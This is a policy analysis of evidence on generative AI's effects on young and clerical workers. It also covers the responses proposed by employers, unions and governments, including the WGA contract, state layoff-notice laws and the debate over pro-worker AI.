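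The size of the decline outside ADP's customers is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised survey weights. The paper presents its findings as descriptive and does not claim to measure AI's effect.

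Other studies from 2026 also disagree. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment initially fell by 5 points and earnings by 13% among the new graduates most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo found that workers with high exposure and adoption had larger declines in finding and switching jobs.

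But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. This held when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The results would be easier to reconcile if graduates in exposed fields were taking worse jobs, which unemployment figures would not capture.

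### Clerical workers and women

The most specific warning in the 2024 report concerns women in clerical jobs, and the evidence on them is thinner. Savage reports that the number of American secretaries and administrative assistants fell from about 3.5 million in 2004, when nearly 97% of them were women, to 2.1 million twenty years later. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so a further decline would not by itself show that generative AI was responsible. Indeed's job adverts for administrative assistants were 5.4% below their pre-pandemic level, according to The Irish Times' *Women at the sharp end as AI takes over administrative roles* (2026), but that does not by itself show that generative AI was responsible either.

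Evidence that separates workers by sex and education comes closer to testing the warning. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, reports estimates of how employment changed between 2017–19 and January 2023–June 2026. Among people with no more than a high school education, each one-point rise in AI exposure went with a 9.5% fall in employment for women and an 8.8% rise for men. Among those with some college education, the figures were a 6% fall for women and a 3.6% rise for men. Women and men with four-year degrees had almost identical small gains.

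One would expect this pattern if clerical jobs were disappearing, because they have long employed women without degrees. But the estimates start several years before ChatGPT, so they also include the effects of the pandemic and the older decline in secretarial work. Remote work further complicates the interpretation, because the white-collar jobs that expose many women to AI are also easier to do from home, as Fortune (2026) notes in its coverage of the Stanford research.

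The payroll data are a partial check. Among jobs that people can't do from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations, which include bank tellers, office clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between more and less exposed jobs also extended to workers as old as 30, so experience may protect these workers less than it protects graduates. But both groups of occupations also include workers who aren't clerks.

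None of these studies isolates AI's effect on clerical employment. Few clerks use AI, which makes the cause of the job losses harder to identify. Employers could be using AI to automate the work themselves, or the losses could come from older software and other changes. A study that followed clerical jobs before and after employers introduced AI would help separate these explanations.

Employment also depends on demand for the service. Government economists expect secretarial employment to keep falling overall. But because health care is expanding, they project 4% growth by 2034 for medical secretaries, one of the vulnerable groups Manning and Aguirre identified.

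## What the report asks of employers, unions and government

When Kinder and colleagues published the report in October 2024, there was even less evidence on job losses than there is now. They argued for acting anyway, because AI's effect on workers depends partly on choices that employers, workers and governments make while the technology is still spreading. They set three priorities: defining good practice for employers, giving workers more influence over how their employers use AI, and developing public policy.

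### A standard for employers

Most organisations will be what Kinder and colleagues call *employer-deployers*, which use AI tools but don't develop them. Businesses have well-known examples of good employers, who pay well, train their staff and offer secure jobs, but they have no equivalent standard for introducing generative AI.

Kinder and colleagues suggest that an employer meeting such a standard would assess the risks and opportunities for its staff, involve them in designing and introducing the new tools, share the gains from higher productivity, and help people move to other work if demand for their skills fell. This is only an outline, and it doesn't specify how much of the gain staff should get or how long an employer should support a clerk whose job has gone.

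Kinder and colleagues make a partly commercial argument to employers. Workers know things about their jobs that managers miss, and a growing body of research cited in the report describes the benefits of involving workers when a company introduces new technology. The report also mentions older comparisons of American and Japanese manufacturers, which found that companies gained a competitive advantage by treating workers as problem solvers.

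That gives companies a good reason to consult staff but less reason to keep them. A company could ask its payroll clerks how they handle unusual cases, build the answers into software and then employ fewer clerks. Kinder and colleagues mention in passing a right for workers to refuse to train AI that will replace them, which would address this problem directly.

The report presents voluntary schemes as a way to test standards that could later inform regulation. One example is the Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity, a set of questions from the non-profit Partnership on AI that helps employers and workers assess risks. Another is a 2023 partnership between the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, and Microsoft, which helped fund the report. The partners aim to educate workers about AI, bring workers' views into its development and promote policies that favour workers.

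Neither scheme binds a bank that wants to automate its back office. Kinder and colleagues describe intense investor pressure to cut labour costs, so voluntary standards will probably appeal most to companies that already treat their staff well.

### The great mismatch

Workers with a strong union depend less on their employer's goodwill. But unions are weakest in most of the industries where AI could change the most work, a pattern Kinder and colleagues call the "great mismatch".

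| Union membership | 2023, as given in the report | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 10% | 10.0% |
| Private sector | 6% | 5.9% |
| Finance | 1% | 0.8% |
| Government | 32.5% | 32.9% |

The newer figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). They leave out October 2025, when a government shutdown stopped the survey, and the union questions go to only a quarter of the monthly sample. The small differences between the two columns therefore mean little. The mismatch is about as large as before.

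Membership is also very low in insurance (1.2%) and in professional and technical services (1.3%), which include law and accounting firms. Education is the main exception, with medium exposure to AI and many union members. Women, who are more exposed than men, are slightly less likely to belong to a union (9.6% versus 10.4%).

Office workers also lack other kinds of organisation. Fast-food workers had Fight for $15, a campaign for a higher minimum wage, and domestic workers have a national alliance. Kinder and colleagues found nothing similar for legal secretaries, HR assistants or bookkeepers.

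### What the Hollywood writers won

The report's main example of workers influencing AI is the 2023 agreement between the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the big film and television studios, described in Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024). AI wasn't among the union's priorities when it began planning for negotiations in late 2022. By May 2023 the union wanted the studios to agree that AI could not write or rewrite scripts, and that nobody could train AI on its members' work. The studios offered annual meetings to discuss technology instead, and American labour law allowed them to refuse to bargain over it. The writers went on strike for 148 days.

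The resulting contract permits AI under conditions listed on the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* page. A writer can use AI if the studio consents, but the studio can't require writers to use it. The studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. Because AI does not count as a writer, a studio can't hand someone an AI-generated screenplay and pay only for a rewrite.

The rule on rewrites protects writers' pay by requiring a studio to pay the full fee for an original screenplay when it hires a writer to fix an AI-generated draft. For a high-budget film, the minimum fee was just over $160,000 for an original screenplay and a little over $40,000 for a rewrite. Because the studio can't save the difference by generating the first draft, it has a reason to use AI only where AI improves the script.

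The writers got less on AI training. The 2023 contract only preserves the union's right to argue that training AI on their scripts breaks the contract or the law. Members have since ratified a new contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the WGA (2026). It keeps the earlier protections and runs until May 2030. Under its terms, as summarised by the WGA, a studio must now notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but this does not amount to a right to be paid or to refuse.

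Few other workers could repeat even what the writers won in 2023. The WGA represents about 11,500 writers and negotiates with all the major studios together, so no studio can undercut the others on writers' minimum pay. Actors went on strike at the same time, which shut down more production, and in a Gallup poll 72% of the public sided with the writers.

Copyright also gave the studios a reason to compromise, because the US Copyright Office protects only work by human authors. A studio that stopped using human writers could lose control of its scripts, whereas a bank that replaced its human bookkeepers would not face this risk.

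The rule on rewrites would also be hard to adapt. Studios buy film scripts one at a time, so a minimum price can remove the saving from AI. But an employer pays bookkeepers a salary and saves money by employing fewer of them, so a comparable agreement would have to cover staffing levels or severance pay.

### How an unorganised bookkeeper could get a say

Kinder and colleagues list several ways to give workers influence without a union in their workplace, but mostly leave open how these would work for office staff.

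One model is the Fast Food Council that California created in 2023, where representatives of industry and labour set standards for the whole industry. A council for insurance could require every insurer to consult staff before automating their work. A bookkeeper at an insurer would gain that right without organising her colleagues. But bookkeepers work in almost every industry, so councils would reach them one industry at a time. It is also unclear who would represent workers in industries where they have no organisations.

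Works councils would suit an HR assistant better. In Germany and Scandinavia, employees elect representatives who can influence how their employer introduces technology. The council covers the whole workplace, so the assistant could vote or stand for election. The Brookings case study warns that American works councils would require changes to labour law, and that many employers and some unions would resist them.

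During the pandemic, Los Angeles tried councils of frontline workers, which met managers, checked that employers followed health rules and reported problems directly to public health officials. Similar councils of office workers could monitor how employers use AI, but only once there were rules to check employers against.

Governments could also attach conditions to contracts and grants, such as requiring companies to consult their staff before introducing AI. This would help only workers at companies that receive public money, such as a bookkeeper at a defence contractor. It is probably the easiest of these options to start with, because governments already set conditions for their suppliers.

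### What government has done since 2024

Kinder and colleagues are more tentative about public policy. They concede that "it is not yet clear what those solutions should be" and that lawmakers would struggle to separate good automation from bad. Besides conditions on procurement, they mainly suggest that government set an example as an employer. It employs about 24 million people, or one American worker in seven, and many of them have unions that negotiate for them.

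Vulnerable clerks are concentrated in state capitals and college towns, so public employers could protect some of the workers who are the report's main concern. But union membership ranges from below 5% of workers in some states to nearly 25% in others, so many of these clerks may have little bargaining power.

In 2024, Kinder and colleagues found no laws on automation that were ready for other states to copy. Several states have since acted, mostly by changing the notices that employers must give before mass layoffs. The table draws on Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) and Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

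| Law or bill | What employers must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Disclose whether layoffs are related to AI | Introduced in 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Address AI's role in layoff notices, and tell applicants when AI is used in hiring | In force since October 2026 |
| California Senate Bill 951 | Add information to layoff notices when AI or other automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses | In force from July 2027 |
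| California Senate Bill 947 | Have a human corroborate a dismissal or disciplinary decision that relies mainly on an automated system | Signed in September 2026 |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department | Proposed in both houses of Congress |

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both Senate bills because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored both bills, says Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version of the dismissal bill in 2025.

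New York's experience suggests that notices may reveal little. No employer cited AI in a notice in the first year. Yet employers across the country attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI between January and November 2026, or 21% of all the cuts counted by Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Some of those cuts were probably in New York. Companies may be more willing to tell investors that AI is making them efficient than to tell a labour department that it is replacing people. An employment lawyer quoted by Giella also blames the lack of clear guidance on what counts.

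Better guidance would still leave two gaps. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* points out that the state's new law does not change the size of layoff that triggers a notice, so a small firm that replaces its only bookkeeper will presumably not have to report it. And in the Stanford payroll data, young workers lost ground mainly because employers hired fewer of them, which layoff notices don't record. Telling workers why they are losing their jobs also doesn't give them any say in the decision.

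### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

By June 2026 there were so many proposals that Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), which builds on the 2024 report, called them a "soup". It sorts them into four groups:

- **Brakes** slow automation to give people time to adjust, without discouraging AI in general. In 2025, for example, Illinois prohibited the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals.
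- **Steers** encourage employers to use AI in ways that improve jobs, or workers to choose less vulnerable occupations. Some New York lawmakers want to tax companies that replace workers with AI, or withhold subsidies from them.
- **Buffers** reduce the harm to people who lose work. New Jersey legislators have introduced bills for a right to retraining.
- **Shifts** change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth that AI creates. A public fund could give everyone a stake in AI companies, for instance.

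This framework groups policies by purpose rather than by who should act, as the 2024 report did, which makes it easier to see what a policy can't do. Retraining, for example, is the most popular response, but it does not create good jobs for people to move into. The framework also treats income support, shorter working weeks and shared ownership as serious options, though the 2024 report hardly discussed them. But it recommends pursuing all four kinds of policy, so it offers little help to a legislator who can afford only one.

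The great mismatch affects legislation as well as bargaining, because existing limits on AI tend to protect workers who are already organised. Unions of faculty, teachers and nurses sponsored recent California laws that stop AI from replacing state university faculty and public school employees, and that keep licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions. The school law may well protect school secretaries, but clerks in banks and insurance companies have no comparable law and few unions to propose one.

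### Whether policy should single out AI

Some economists would rather help everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, by a researcher who has worked with Kinder, proposes repairing unemployment insurance, which exists in every state and doesn't require anyone to predict which jobs AI will eliminate. Such predictions can be badly wrong. A decade ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but the profession is now more popular than ever, so a special subsidy for radiologists would have been wasted.

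Furman (2024) makes a broader version of this case in *Policies for the future of work should be based on its past*. He wants governments to take technology mostly as given and spend more on education, on matching people to jobs and, if necessary, on redistribution. The United States spends only 0.1% of GDP on programmes that prepare people for work and help them find it, about a twentieth of Denmark's share. He also favours wage insurance, which replaces part of the income people lose when they have to take a lower-paid job.

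New York's layoff notices support this view. No employer declared in them that AI had caused a layoff, so if help had depended on such a declaration, nobody there would have received any. A secretary with few savings needs the same support whether she lost her job to a chatbot, older software or a recession.

Unemployment insurance mostly covers people who had a job and lost it. Readers of The Argument's article objected that it lasts only about half a year and excludes students who never found a first job. Excluding them is a serious gap if AI's main effect so far has been to reduce the hiring of young people. Wage insurance has the same problem. Furman's proposals on education and job matching would do more for new graduates.

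General support also reaches workers only after their employer has decided to automate, so it gives them no influence over how the employer uses AI. The report's first two priorities are meant to give them that influence. The two approaches are compatible, and the Brookings framework includes better unemployment insurance among its buffers. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, adds that uncertainty about the scale of job losses does not justify failing to help workers now. That is a good reply to people who want to wait, but Furman and The Argument do not want to wait. They disagree about which policies will hold up if the forecasts are wrong.

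### Whether governments can steer the technology

In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) want to change the kind of AI companies build. They argue that the market underinvests in AI that works alongside people, partly because developers and their business customers have poor incentives and partly because the industry is ideologically attached to automation.

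They define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skill and expertise more valuable. *Building pro-worker AI*, their Brookings summary of the paper, distinguishes five kinds of technology. By this definition, technology that creates new tasks for people is always pro-worker and automation never is. The other three kinds make workers better at their existing tasks, make machines more productive, or let less expert people do specialised work, and each may or may not be pro-worker.

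Augmentation can also hurt workers, which complicates the 2024 report's distinction between augmentation and automation. If AI helps a bookkeeper handle twice as many accounts but her employer has no more accounts to give her, the employer may need half as many bookkeepers. If the same tool lets a novice do her job, the novice gains, but the bookkeeper's experience loses value.

Furman calls the idea of developing AI to complement workers without replacing them "entirely unrealistic". Economists struggle to predict which inventions will complement workers and sometimes disagree even afterwards. Many companies develop technology, and they will not all give up the profits from replacing people. He expects that a government trying to redirect innovation would probably just get less of it. The economist Joshua Gans writes in *WTF is pro worker AI* that after reading the paper he still doesn't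 know what the term means.

These objections are strongest against policies that require officials to pick the right tools, such as grants and prizes for pro-worker AI. They are weaker against the proposal to bring taxes on hiring and training people closer to taxes on buying equipment and software, because a finance ministry could do that without deciding whether any product is pro-worker. Employers would still choose their own technology, but the tax system would give them less reason to prefer software to staff.

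Another of the nine proposals, from Acemoglu and colleagues, is to loosen licensing rules so that people with AI tools can do work now reserved for specialists. A nurse, for example, might do some of what only a doctor may do today. This conflicts with the new laws in Illinois and California, which reserve more work for qualified humans. Those laws protect people who already hold the jobs, but similar rules could keep out a former medical secretary who might do more skilled work with AI's help.
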